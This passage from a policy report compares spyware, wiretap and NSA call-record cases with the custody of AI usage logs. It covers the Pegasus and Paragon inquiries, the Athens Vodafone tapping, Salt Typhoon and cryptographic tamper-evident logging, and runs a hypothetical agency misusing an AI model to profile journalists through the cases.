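This is good evidence against the charge that the police routinely hacked phones without orders, because the list of infections came from the system and not from the police. However, the team had only NSO's word that the log was complete and that nobody could alter it. NSO had an obvious interest in clearing its product, and Malay Mail's *Israeli inquiry checking NSO database over police wiretap allegations* (2022) reported that the company had publicly vouched for the log during the inquiry.

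The log also recorded little about what happened after an infection. Pegasus had collected material that the police had no power to take, such as contacts, notes and messages from before the court order. Police rules forbade officers to use this material, and the team found no written evidence of its use in 25 sample checks. The team reached no clear finding on whether officers had looked at the material. It did not have time to check whether every interception had stopped when the order ran out.

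### What a later audit found

In January 2026 a separate audit by Israel's State Comptroller, *שימוש בכלים טכנולוגיים לצורכי אכיפה*, gave a much worse picture of police practice. It covers more tools and follows the collected material further. The auditors examined 12 targets of one unnamed tool and found that, for 11 of them, the police had exported, viewed or used forbidden material, or taken some other prohibited step with it. An infection log would not show these actions, because they happened after the infection.

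The audit also found 19 installations between 2019 and 2021 that were illegal or of doubtful legality. Most were honest mistakes, such as infecting the wrong person's phone. The police and the justice ministry replied that these were failed attempts, but the Comptroller said that in some cases the operators' own records from the time showed a completed installation.

Those records were poor. The auditors found 407 court orders that the police had apparently carried out but not marked as used, and could not reconstruct everything the police had done to a given target. Three of the four interception tools had no link to the system that held the orders, so no software checked for an order before an officer used one of those three tools.

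The court orders were often loose. Of the orders for intercepting computer communications, 89% were of exceptional types that let the police add details after the judge had signed, usually another phone number and occasionally a new target. Merari and her colleagues had found that the great majority of infected numbers appeared in an order. Where a number did not, a police officer had approved it and no judge had considered that phone.

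Calcalist's *Prohibited, serious, and offensive* (2026) goes too far in presenting the audit as full confirmation of the newspaper's original story. The newspaper had withdrawn some of its more sensational claims after the interim report, and Israel's State Comptroller mostly found excess and carelessness, not secret campaigns against protesters. The article's criticism of Merari is stronger, because she worked in the office that was supposed to supervise police wiretapping, and the Comptroller's *Comptroller Englman is publishing a special report* (2026) faults that office for failing to find out what the tools could do. The police say they have since put the lessons of Merari's report into practice.

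### Paragon and the Italian journalists

At the end of January 2025, WhatsApp warned more than 90 people that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. Seven were in Italy, according to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists' phones were infiltrated with spyware*. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor-in-chief of the news site Fanpage, and two founders of Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea. On February 14, Paragon and Italy's two intelligence agencies suspended use of the system.

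COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the agencies, then investigated. The agencies kept Graphite's log on servers they controlled, and Paragon could not read it from outside. The committee's representatives searched the agencies' database and audit logs for Cancellato's number and did not find it, according to *Italian lawmakers say Italy used spyware to target phones of immigration activists*. They also found no legal request to spy on him. In its June 5 report, the committee confirmed that the agencies had put Mediterranea's founders and another activist under surveillance, and judged this lawful. It suggested that one of Paragon's foreign customers might have targeted Cancellato.

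Four days later the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published Paragon's version, which the European Federation of Journalists (2025) summarised. Paragon said it had offered to help the Italian government establish whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato, and had ended the contract when the authorities declined. Italian intelligence sources did not deny refusing an inspection of the logs, and told reporters they had ruled it out months earlier on national security grounds, according to Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy's intel committee to declassify spyware hearing*. The committee voted to publish the transcript of its closed April 9 hearing to defend its work.

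Neither Paragon nor the agencies are neutral. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) warns that Paragon was protecting its commercial image, but agrees with the company that the investigation into the Fanpage journalists was inadequate. The agencies also had a reasonable objection, since an inspector from a foreign company might see whom else they were watching. Other governments have similar worries. Euronews' *Polonia* (2026) reported in October that Pegasus had sent data from Poland abroad without any control. Still, the Israeli team had got a vendor's staff to answer set questions on the customer's premises, and a search for one number would have revealed very little.

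Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, looks for traces that spyware leaves in a phone's system records. On June 12 it confirmed that Graphite had infected the iPhones of a second Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino, and a prominent European journalist who remained anonymous. The same Paragon customer appeared to have targeted both. *Researchers confirm two journalists were hacked with Paragon spyware* reported that the anonymous journalist's infection dated from January and early February, when the Italian agencies were still using Graphite. Citizen Lab did not say which government was responsible.

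Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* explains that finding no trace on Cancellato's Android phone does not prove that nobody hacked it, because Android keeps only sporadic records, which the phone may have overwritten. The committee's search also found nothing, but that does not rule out a hack by another Paragon customer. Paragon was in the best position to ask all of its customers whether they were responsible, but it has not published an answer.

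*Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Paragon had not responded to the requests Italian prosecutors had sent through Israel. In November the migrant-rescue group Sea-Watch said that someone had also spied on its Italian spokesperson's phone (Il Post, *L'ong Sea-Watch dice che la sua portavoce in Italia è stata spiata*, 2026).

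### Why a right to inspect is weak

Outsiders raised the alarm in both countries, a newspaper in Israel and WhatsApp in Italy. A vendor that doesn't see ordinary use has no grounds of its own to suspect abuse, and it has the usual commercial reason not to look for it.

An agency that keeps the logs can refuse to let the supplier inspect them. Israel's attorney general had authority over the police inquiry and ordered the police to stop using Pegasus while it lasted. Paragon had no such authority over Italy's intelligence agencies and could only end the service, the same late remedy that AI companies have against the Pentagon and that Microsoft used against Unit 8200. Ending a contract may deter the next customer, but it does not reveal to a victim or a judge who gave the order, and the agency that refused to open the log still holds it.

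Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, interviewed spyware victims in five European countries and found that only the Greek case had led to a criminal conviction. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware. Their sentences are suspended until an appeal, and nobody has identified the people who ordered the surveillance. The Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis, one of the victims, had waited almost five years for a ruling.

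An infection log may also leave out the worst part of an abuse. Poland's anti-corruption bureau had Pegasus put on Krzysztof Brejza's phone while he was running the opposition's election campaign. Brejza told Rijtano that the spies took 85,000 messages. National television then broadcast altered versions of them. The log might prove that the bureau infected the phone, but it would not show who edited the messages or passed them on.

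### How far the comparison holds for AI

An AI log would reveal more than a spyware log about what the agency wanted and received, because users often state their purpose in the prompt and the log would also contain the output. The Israeli team worked with phone numbers and times, and had to infer the rest from court orders. An inspector who opened the log in CE-0209 would see that the analysts wanted a reporter's sources.

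Inspectors would have difficulty knowing where to look in the logs. The Israeli police used Pegasus hundreds of times over several years, so a small team could check every infection against the court order it required. An agency with a thousand analysts might send its model more prompts than that in an hour, most of them harmless, and the law usually doesn't require a separate order for each prompt. Inspectors would have to search for names or draw samples, and sampling has the same weaknesses here as in the FBI's audits.

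AI misuse also leaves fewer traces outside the agency. Spyware has to enter the victim's phone, where WhatsApp, Apple or Citizen Lab may detect it. A model that reads telephone records and border data already in the agency's files leaves nothing on the phone to detect. If an inspection can start only after an outside complaint, most AI abuse would probably never be inspected. Outsiders would have to learn of it from a leak inside the agency, or from an odd remark by an official who knows too much, instead of from a warning by WhatsApp.

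Software could partly make up for this. A contract could let the vendor receive a monthly count of high risk scores, like those Claude Gov already records, without any of the text. If the count rose unusually, the vendor would have its own grounds for suspicion and could inspect the entries behind the rise. But the agency would still control the network that produced the count, and it could resist an inspection even more firmly than Italy did, because prompts reveal more than phone numbers.

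### The journalists' files under a right of inspection

Suppose the agency in CE-0209 runs the model on its own servers, with a log that only the vendor has the credentials to open, as with Pegasus in Israel. The contract lets the vendor inspect the log if it has reason to suspect abuse. In March the analysts build their files, and no sign of abuse reaches the vendor. The journalists' phones have no spyware on them, so no technology company warns the journalists.

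In September an official lets slip to one of the reporters that the ministry knows who she has been meeting. Her newspaper publishes the story, and the supplier asks to inspect the log. The agency replies that the matter is secret. If the supplier ends the contract, the agency moves to a competitor's model and retires the old servers. The supplier never had a copy of the log, so there may be none left when the court asks for it in November.

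The result is better if the court can order the inspection. The vendor's staff would come to the agency with the court's list of journalists' names and extract every entry that mentions them, including any that an administrator has deleted from the ordinary interface. The judge would get the prompts and the profiles, which the supervisors could not have rewritten without the vendor's help. Comparing these entries with the approvals, as the Israeli team did with court orders, would reveal nothing wrong. The judge would still need the espionage file, which no contract with an AI company gives access to.

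For this arrangement to work, the contract would have to let a court or an inspector general start an inspection even if the supplier suspects nothing and the agency does not consent. It would also have to require both parties to preserve the log and the means of opening it after the service ends. The agency would still have the only copy and could destroy the servers, although it would have to explain to the judge why they were gone.

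## Records divided between telephone carriers and the state

An agency that holds the only copy of a log can destroy it. Telephone interception has long addressed this problem by dividing the work between organisations. The state decides whom to listen to, and the telephone company runs the equipment that carries the call. Each keeps a record of its own part, and a court usually keeps another, so an inquiry can compare records from different organisations.

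### How a lawful wiretap works

To tap a phone in an ordinary American criminal case, an investigator gives a judge a sworn statement describing the crime, the number to be tapped and why other methods won't work. If the judge agrees, they issue an order that lasts up to 30 days. The investigator takes the order to the carrier (the telephone company), where an employee checks it and turns on the tap. The carrier's switch, the computer that connects calls, then sends a copy of each call to equipment controlled by the investigator's agency. The agency records the calls, and the carrier doesn't need to listen to or keep them.

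When the order ends, the agency must give the recordings to the judge, who seals them and decides where they are stored. Nobody may destroy them for ten years. The people named in the order normally receive notice within 90 days that the agency listened to them, although the judge can postpone the notice. National-security wiretaps follow a different law, and their targets usually never find out.

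The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone carriers and helps implement the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). According to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), CALEA requires carriers to build networks that can intercept a subscriber's calls, supply data on who called whom, and deliver both to the government. Carriers must do this unobtrusively and protect communications that the interception order doesn't cover. Section 105 is the most important provision for custody. It allows an interception inside a carrier's switching premises to start only with a court order or other lawful authority, and only if one of the carrier's own employees deliberately activates it.

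The carrier also has to document each interception. The FCC's *Maintaining secure and accurate records* (2016) lists what the record must contain, including the telephone number, the time the tap began, the officer who presented the order and the person who signed it. A named employee of the carrier must certify the record. The rule covers both lawful and unauthorized interceptions. According to the version of the rules on CustomsMobile, a carrier that discovers an unlawful tap on its premises, or learns that outsiders have compromised a lawful one, must tell the affected police agencies within a reasonable time.

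Under these rules, the carrier decides what counts as a reasonable time to keep the records and is responsible for their accuracy, according to FindLaw's *Maintaining secure and accurate records*. The FCC requires each carrier to file a plan describing how it will comply, but does not prescribe a template.

The evidence of one criminal wiretap therefore ends up in several places:

| Record | Who keeps it | What an inquiry can learn from it |
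|---|---|---|
| Application and order | Court | Why the agency suspected this person, and which judge agreed |
| Certified record of the interception | Carrier | Which number the carrier tapped, when it began and who presented the order |
| List of active taps in the switch | Carrier | Which calls the switch is copying at the moment |
| Recordings | Agency, then wherever the judge directs | What people said |
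| Case file | Agency | What investigators did with the material |

European carriers generally follow standards from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which national laws adopt in different ways. The standards divide the connection between carrier and agency into three channels. The first carries administrative messages, such as the instruction to start a tap and the reference number of the warrant. The second carries data about the call, including the numbers, the times and sometimes the location. The third carries the call itself. Because the instruction has its own channel, the carrier can keep a record of it without storing any conversation.

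ETSI's requirements for these records are in some ways stricter than the American ones. The carrier should record every activation, including mistaken and unauthorized ones. The entry can include the target, the start and end times, the facility that received the calls, the employee who entered the instruction and the warrant behind it. Only designated staff should be able to open these records. The American list requires a start time but no end time, so a carrier could comply and still be unable to show that a tap stopped when the order expired. The Israeli inquiry into police use of Pegasus ran out of time to check this point.

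### Why neither side should be able to listen alone

An agency that wants to wiretap someone unlawfully has to get the carrier to activate the tap. It can forge an order, or mislead or recruit a carrier employee, but each method involves another person and should leave a record outside the agency. A carrier's engineer who wants to eavesdrop can access the switch but has no order authorising the tap, so it should stand out when someone compares the active taps with the authorised ones.

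In Russia, the security service can intercept communications without the carrier's help. Its equipment connects directly to the networks, and its officers can start a tap without showing anyone an order. Russian rules also prohibited the equipment from logging interceptions. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia's system violated the right to private life. One reason was that supervisors could not discover interceptions made without a court order if there were no logs.

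Dividing the records also fails if the carriers and the state cooperate. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several American carriers gave the NSA access to calls and call records without court orders, at the White House's request. The public learned of the wiretapping four years later from the New York Times, and in 2008 Congress protected the companies from lawsuits over it. The carriers' separate records did not expose the programme, because the companies had as much reason as the government to keep quiet. AI vendors with large defence contracts could be in a similar position.

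### The tapped phones in Athens

Greece had a different failure in 2004 and 2005, when somebody used a carrier's interception equipment without the carrier's knowledge and, as far as anyone has shown, without the Greek state's. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. The victims were about a hundred Vodafone Greece customers, including Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior naval staff, peace activists and a US embassy employee.

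Vodafone's switches came from the Swedish company Ericsson, whose interception system used two programs. Staff entered authorised requests in one, and the other, inside the switch, copied the calls. Each program kept its own list of numbers. If a number appeared on the switch's list but not on the list of requests, somebody was probably tapping it illegally, and a routine audit could find the mismatch.

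Vodafone had only half of this system. An upgrade in early 2003 added the copying program to its switches, but the company had not bought the program for entering requests. The switches could therefore tap phones, but Vodafone had no list of authorised taps to check against the taps actually running.

In the days before the Athens Olympics opened in August 2004, the intruders installed hidden software on three switches. They added it to a fourth in October. The software sent copies of the victims' calls to mobile phones that the intruders had registered that summer. It started the copying directly, without a request from an employee, so there was no record of a request. It stored the tapped numbers in its own part of the switch's memory instead of the official register, and it could suspend the switch's log while the intruders worked. Technicians who listed the running programs or checked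 the software for changes apparently saw nothing unusual.

On January 24, 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from reaching customers. The switch reported the failures automatically, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson examined the backups that the switches regularly made of their memory and found the tapped numbers, then the hidden program of about 6,500 lines of code. Older backups showed which phones the intruders had tapped, when, and whom the victims had called, but not what anyone said.

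The computer scientist Steven Bellovin concluded in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) that logging matters to everyone who designs or runs a system, because the logs that help an investigation are often not security logs. The intruders had defeated the records designed to expose wiretaps, but not an error report about text messages or the backups kept for repairs. Similarly, a court investigating CE-0209 might learn more from an AI vendor's billing data or crash reports than from an audit log that the agency's supervisors knew about and had prepared for.

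### How the evidence was lost

Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on March 4. Vodafone isolated it three days later, and on March 8 the company's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered the software removed. He later said the company had to react immediately. On March 9 Costas Tsalikidis, who was in charge of Vodafone's network planning, died in an apparent suicide. Koronias told the prime minister's office and the minister of public order on March 10. Vodafone did not go directly to the police or to ADAE, Greece's independent communications privacy authority.

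By then, some of the best evidence had gone, and more disappeared during the investigation:

| Evidence | What happened to it | What it might have shown |
|---|---|---|
| The switches' transaction logs | Vodafone kept them for only five days, because billing data took up the disk space | How and when the intruders installed the software |
| The running software | Vodafone removed it, which almost certainly warned the intruders | Where the phones receiving the calls were |
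| Logs of who had accessed the management system | Vodafone upgraded two of three servers in July 2005 and, against its own policy, kept no backup | Whose account the intruders used |
| Visitor books at one site | Vodafone destroyed them when their six-month retention period ended | Who was in the building when the January update went wrong |

The visitor books matter because the last person to access the switch before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge, according to a state report. One of the four switches was on the campus of Intracom, a Greek company that wrote software for Ericsson. Visitors to it had to pass Intracom's gate as well as Vodafone's, so both companies should have recorded them. After Vodafone destroyed its books, only Intracom's remained, and those would not list Intracom's own staff, some of whom had the rare skills needed to write the hidden program. Keeping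 records with two parties can therefore still leave a gap if each party omits its own staff.

A short retention period, a server upgrade and a hasty attempt to stop the tapping are enough to explain these losses without a cover-up. Prevelakis and Spinellis also blame the Greek police, who could have seized the equipment but were apparently worried about disrupting the telephone network. The police instead interviewed employees and relied on information from Vodafone. An investigator of a misused AI system would face the same choice if thousands of other people still needed the system for their work.

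Five investigations began within weeks of the discovery. Investigators established how the software worked and whom it had targeted, but not who had installed it. ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006, and later fined Ericsson about €7 million. The Register (2007) reported that by July 2007 the police had arrested nobody and the government was about to re-examine Tsalikidis's death. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former CIA officer who had worked at the US embassy. Two years later the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had not investigated Tsalikidis's death adequately. No conviction for the wiretapping is publicly known.

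The fines show that a regulator can punish a custodian for losing control of its system, but they did not recover the evidence. Prevelakis and Spinellis worry that heavy blame also encourages companies to hide incidents. They prefer aviation's approach, in which outside agencies closely monitor manufacturers and airlines before anything goes wrong.

### Salt Typhoon and the lists of wiretaps

The Greek intruders wanted to hear conversations, but a foreign intelligence service may be just as interested in the carrier's records of whom the state is watching. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, gained access to some of these records in the United States.

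The intrusions became public in September 2024. The FCC says the hackers infiltrated at least eight American communications companies, as part of a campaign that affected dozens of countries. They got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records in bulk, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some of the information that American police and intelligence agencies had requested under court orders.

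That last category is the most relevant to AI logs. The carrier turns on the taps, so it has to know which numbers the government wants tapped. If Chinese intelligence obtained a list of those numbers, it could check the list for its own agents and warn them. The government has not said publicly how much of the information the hackers copied or which investigations the breach exposed. But giving a private company a record of the state's secret work is clearly dangerous, even if the company holds only part of that record.

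On January 15, 2025, two months after that statement and five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 of CALEA required carriers to secure their whole networks against unlawful interception. To comply, carriers would probably need to take basic measures such as changing default passwords, restricting each employee's access and fixing known flaws.

The FCC's new leadership withdrew the ruling that November. Its main legal argument was that section 105 covers interceptions "within its switching premises", which is narrower than a carrier's entire network. It also argued that the section concerns live communications, not stored information, and that the FCC could not enforce the statute without first making rules in the normal way. On policy, it objected that the ruling applied the same vague duty to every carrier without saying which weaknesses to fix first.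 It preferred to rely on the carriers' voluntary promises to patch equipment faster, review access and share more information.

The argument about the statute's wording is reasonable, but it leaves a gap. A list of past and present wiretaps is mostly stored information, so on this reading section 105 does not protect it. The separate rule on interception records still requires carriers to keep them securely, but it does not specify how. The FCC acknowledges in its order that attackers are still exploiting some of the flaws that Salt Typhoon used. Commissioner Gomez, who dissented, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the hack had shown how little incentive companies have to fix such weaknesses.

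There is still no full official account of the intrusions. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated the 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's servers, was examining Salt Typhoon when the new administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Congress has since looked at parts of the problem. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned firms had kept equipment, data-centre space or network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used.

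In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a telecom security bill. It would set up a working group of companies, suppliers, experts and officials to agree on good security practices, and companies could choose to seek certification (The Record, *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*). The certification would be independent (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*), which may help customers, including the government, choose a safer carrier. But the bill would not require a careless carrier to improve, even though that carrier would still hold the names of people under surveillance.

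### The NSA's store of American call records

In a wiretap, the agency and the carrier hold different records of the same event. The NSA's phone records programme is a useful comparison because the custodian changed partway through. The NSA kept the records itself until 2015, when Congress left them with the carriers.

From May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court required carriers to give the NSA daily copies of their call records. The records showed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them concerned people who were not suspected of anything. The court allowed the collection because the NSA accepted strict limits on searching the records. Analysts could search for a number only if they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with particular terrorist groups.

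The NSA broke this rule from the start. Every day, its software compared Americans' new call records with an alert list of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Judge Reggie Walton noted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009, about 11%, had the required justification.

The NSA explained that some of its staff thought the rule applied only to records already in its archive. Walton pointed out that the NSA itself decided when to archive a record, so this reading would have made the rule optional.

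The court had not noticed for more than two years because it relied on the NSA's incorrect descriptions of the system. In its first report, in August 2006, the NSA told the court that it had checked all 3,980 numbers then on the list. The lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was true, but nobody corrected the mistake, and later reports repeated it. In the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), the government admitted that the descriptions were inaccurate. The NSA added that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

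Other violations were similar. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the call records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA suspended their access, gave them more training and changed the software so that analysts had to choose to include these records. One analyst did not install the new version, and two others searched the records using another 280 unchecked numbers after the changes. In early 2009 the NSA also found that a separate tool had been searching the records improperly since 2006.

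Walton concluded that the safeguards had been broken so often that they had "never functioned effectively". The NSA could keep collecting the records, but its analysts needed the court's permission for each search unless someone's life was in immediate danger. The court restored their normal access that September, after the NSA reviewed the whole system.

The order describes confusion and poor supervision, not analysts spying on personal enemies. This matters for custody because even an agency that isn't trying to hide anything can mislead the court that supervises it. A court that gets only a summary of a log depends on the agency to understand its own software. The same problem could easily arise with an AI system that automatically sends requests to several models and databases. Similarly, the FBI's audits could not find searches that its software failed to record.

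### Carriers or a private third party

The public learned the scale of the programme in June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked an order that the court had issued to a carrier. President Obama appointed a review group of five outside experts. In December it concluded that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The group recommended that the government stop storing the records, that the carriers or a private third party hold them instead, and that the government need a court order to search them.

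Leaving the records with the carriers and moving them to a third party both had drawbacks. The carriers didn't want to become an arm of the intelligence services or to redesign their systems for the NSA's searches. They also kept records in different formats, and only for as long as their business or existing regulations required. A single third party could have put all the records into one searchable database. But in a speech in January 2014, Obama objected that such a body would be doing the government's work at greater expense, with more legal uncertainty and possibly less accountability. A third party would also have recreated the central store of everyone's calls that had alarmed people.

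In the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, Congress chose to leave the telephone records with the carriers, and the NSA stopped collecting them in bulk that November. To search the records, the NSA had to persuade the surveillance court that a particular number was linked to international terrorism. It then sent the number to the carriers, which returned records of that number's calls and of calls made by the numbers it had been in contact with. The Act did not require the carriers to keep records longer than they otherwise would.

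The new system made abuse harder. An analyst could no longer search a database of almost everybody's calls for any American they chose, and each search now involved a judge and a company outside the NSA. The NSA still received many records, because each search covered two steps of contact. If each number is in contact with 100 others, one search can return the records of up to 10,000 numbers. In 2017 the NSA had 40 targets under the new system and received more than 534 million call records, counting duplicates.

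### The carriers' mistakes

The transfer also created a new kind of error, because the NSA now depended on what the carriers sent it. In 2018 the agency announced that it had received some records it had no authority to have and could not reliably separate them from the rest. It had therefore begun on May 23 to delete all the call records it had obtained under the programme since 2015. A carrier sent more unauthorised records that October, according to documents the government later released to the American Civil Liberties Union.

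The NSA could not see inside the carriers' systems to find the cause, and the carriers had designed those systems for billing customers, not for intelligence searches. Two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) wrote in a statement attached to its report that the NSA had made considerable efforts to fix the problems, but they kept coming back. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019, and the law that allowed it expired in March 2020.

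The same statement puts the programme's cost at more than $100 million over the three years it ran. The board's report found that the programme had produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two contained information the FBI did not already have. After one of them, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action. The other led it to open an investigation.

These figures are strong evidence against the programme, but not against having the carriers hold the records, because the review group had reached much the same view of the programme's value when the NSA held them. The recurring errors are evidence against the new arrangement, at least where one party must search another's systems without being able to inspect them. For an AI log, the parties would need to agree on a common format and test it with invented entries before an investigator has to rely on it.

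### How far the comparison holds for AI

Phone records are surveillance data about what ordinary people did, and leaving them with carriers protects those people from the state. An AI log mainly records what the state did, so storing it separately would protect the evidence from the officials whose conduct it describes, though the prompts may also contain a lot of private information.

This difference affects how an agency should respond to a mistake. When the NSA deleted three years of call records, it gave up data it should never have had, and most privacy advocates had wanted it to keep less. If an agency deleted three years of prompts because a few were improper, it would destroy the evidence of the improper ones. Deleting prompts after a short period would also mainly help an agency that has something to hide, whereas deleting call records early protects the carrier's customers.

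The closer equivalent of an AI log is the record of the NSA's searches. It would show which analyst looked up which number and why. After 2015, the court approved the numbers and the carriers received them, so two outside bodies had some evidence of what the NSA was looking for. An AI log could be divided in a similar way, with the agency keeping the prompts and outputs and the vendor keeping the times, the number of requests and a copy of the authorisation for each case. Each party would create its own record as it did its part of the work, whereas splitting a key among several holders would still leave a single complete log.

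### A divided log in the case of the journalists

Suppose the agency in CE-0209 has an arrangement modelled on a wiretap. The vendor could require a court order for each case in which analysts want to build files on named people, since requiring one for every prompt would be impractical. In early March, the supervisors would have to persuade a judge that the leaks were a matter for counter-espionage. The vendor's employee would check the order and open an account that worked only for that case and expired with the order.

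The judge is the most valuable part of this arrangement because, in every earlier version of the case, the approval came from supervisors who wanted the work done. Here someone outside the agency would ask in March for evidence of espionage, and might well ask who the subjects were. If the law instead let the agency's own director sign the authorisation, the vendor would receive a valid document and open the account, and its record would prove only that the director had signed.

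The supervisors could still lie to the judge or keep quiet about the subjects' jobs. But by November their sworn application would be in the court's files, where they could not rewrite it, and the court could compare the people named in it with the people in the prompts. Comparing the vendor's times and totals with the agency's log would reveal missing entries, but not rewritten ones. Vodafone's experience suggests that somebody has to make that comparison regularly and preserve both records as soon as a problem appears.

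The journalists might not hear about any of this. In a criminal wiretap, they would normally receive a notice after the order expired. But the supervisors' decision to label the case counter-espionage would probably also place it under the national-security rules, so the agency would not have to tell them.

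## Methods that show whether a log has been altered

Cryptographic methods can reveal that an agency has rewritten entries in its log, which a vendor's times and totals can't. An outsider who has only a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) can detect a later change to any entry in a tamper-evident log, even if they have never seen the log. Schneier and Kelsey state in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that cryptography can reveal that a custodian deleted entries but can't stop the deletion.

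### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on the entry's text and on the hash before it. If x_i is the text of entry i and H is the hash function, then

h_i = H(h_(i-1), x_i)

The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. Here is a chain of four entries from CE-0209. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after someone edits entry 2 |
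|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyst 4471 logs in | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Prompt: profile the reporter | a94b | 03d8 |
| 3 | Search of border-crossing database | 51f0 | e6b2 |
| 4 | Output: four-page profile | d82a | 19c7 |

Suppose a supervisor changes "reporter" to "embassy clerk" in entry 2. The new text produces the hash 03d8, which doesn't match the stored a94b. If the supervisor replaces the stored hash too, entry 3's hash stops matching, because it was computed from a94b. To hide the edit, the supervisor has to recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards.

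Someone who controls the whole log can easily rewrite it and recompute the hashes. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes software that processes more than 130,000 entries a second. At that speed, an administrator could rebuild a million entries in about eight seconds, and the new chain would be internally consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges that an auditor can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the log with a hash stored elsewhere.

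The agency therefore has to give its latest hash to someone outside. If a court received d82a in March and the log of the same four entries ends in 19c7 in November, the log has changed. The court's hash can reveal a change to any of the four entries, because each of them went into it, but it doesn't disclose their content. It can also reveal a change to the last entry, which a chain alone can't do. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed the change at nine of them and missed only the final entry, which has no later entry to check it against.

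*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) introduced linked hashes as a way to prove when a document existed. A customer sends a document's hash to a time-stamping service and gets back a signed certificate, which includes details of the previous customer's request. The service also tells the customer who made the next request. Anyone who doubts the date can ask the customers before and after for their certificates. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert it into a sequence that its customers' certificates already record. The only way left for the service to cheat is to invent a chain of fake customers too long for anyone to check.

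A company called Surety has used the idea since 1995. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company was still printing its current hash in the New York Times in 2018. A newspaper is a good place for a hash because nobody can recall and alter every copy.

The custodian can still rewrite anything it has added since the last deposit. If the agency deposits a hash every evening, the supervisor has until evening to change the day's prompts.

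A chain can also remain verifiable after the planned deletion of sensitive text. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the content, so an administrator can erase old text and the remaining hashes still match. The chain records the erasure as a new entry. Deleting old text would leave less for a thief to steal, but the agency in CE-0209 could use the same feature to erase its March prompts on schedule. The court would then have proof that the prompts had existed but could not read them.

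### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward when a court should see only a few entries from a secret log. To check one entry against the latest hash, the court needs material from every entry after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much easier. The custodian hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then pairs up those hashes, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. If a_1 to a_4 are the hashes of four entries, then

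root = H(H(a_1, a_2), H(a_3, a_4))

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the agency gives the court entry 2, the hash a_1, and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The court computes the root and compares it with the one the agency deposited. A proof for a log of four entries therefore needs two hashes besides the entry, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Doubling a single entry 20 times gives 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of about a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

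In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach tested a version on a log of 80 million events. A proof took 3 KB, while an ordinary hash chain might need 800 MB. Their design also lets a custodian prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged, by supplying a few hashes from which an auditor can work out both days' roots. A court that received a root every day could therefore check that the agency had only added entries.

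This suits an intelligence agency, which could prove that its prompts about journalists were genuine without revealing the names of suspected spies. But the agency would choose which prompts to hand over, and proving that one entry is in the log doesn't prove that there are no others like it. Crosby and Wallach's tree partly solves this problem because it can carry labels as well as hashes, so the custodian can prove that a search returned every entry with a given label. If the vendor's classifier had labelled the March prompts "Targeting of journalist", the agency could not secretly hold some of them back, although it could still hold back any that the classifier missed.

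### Keys that protect earlier entries

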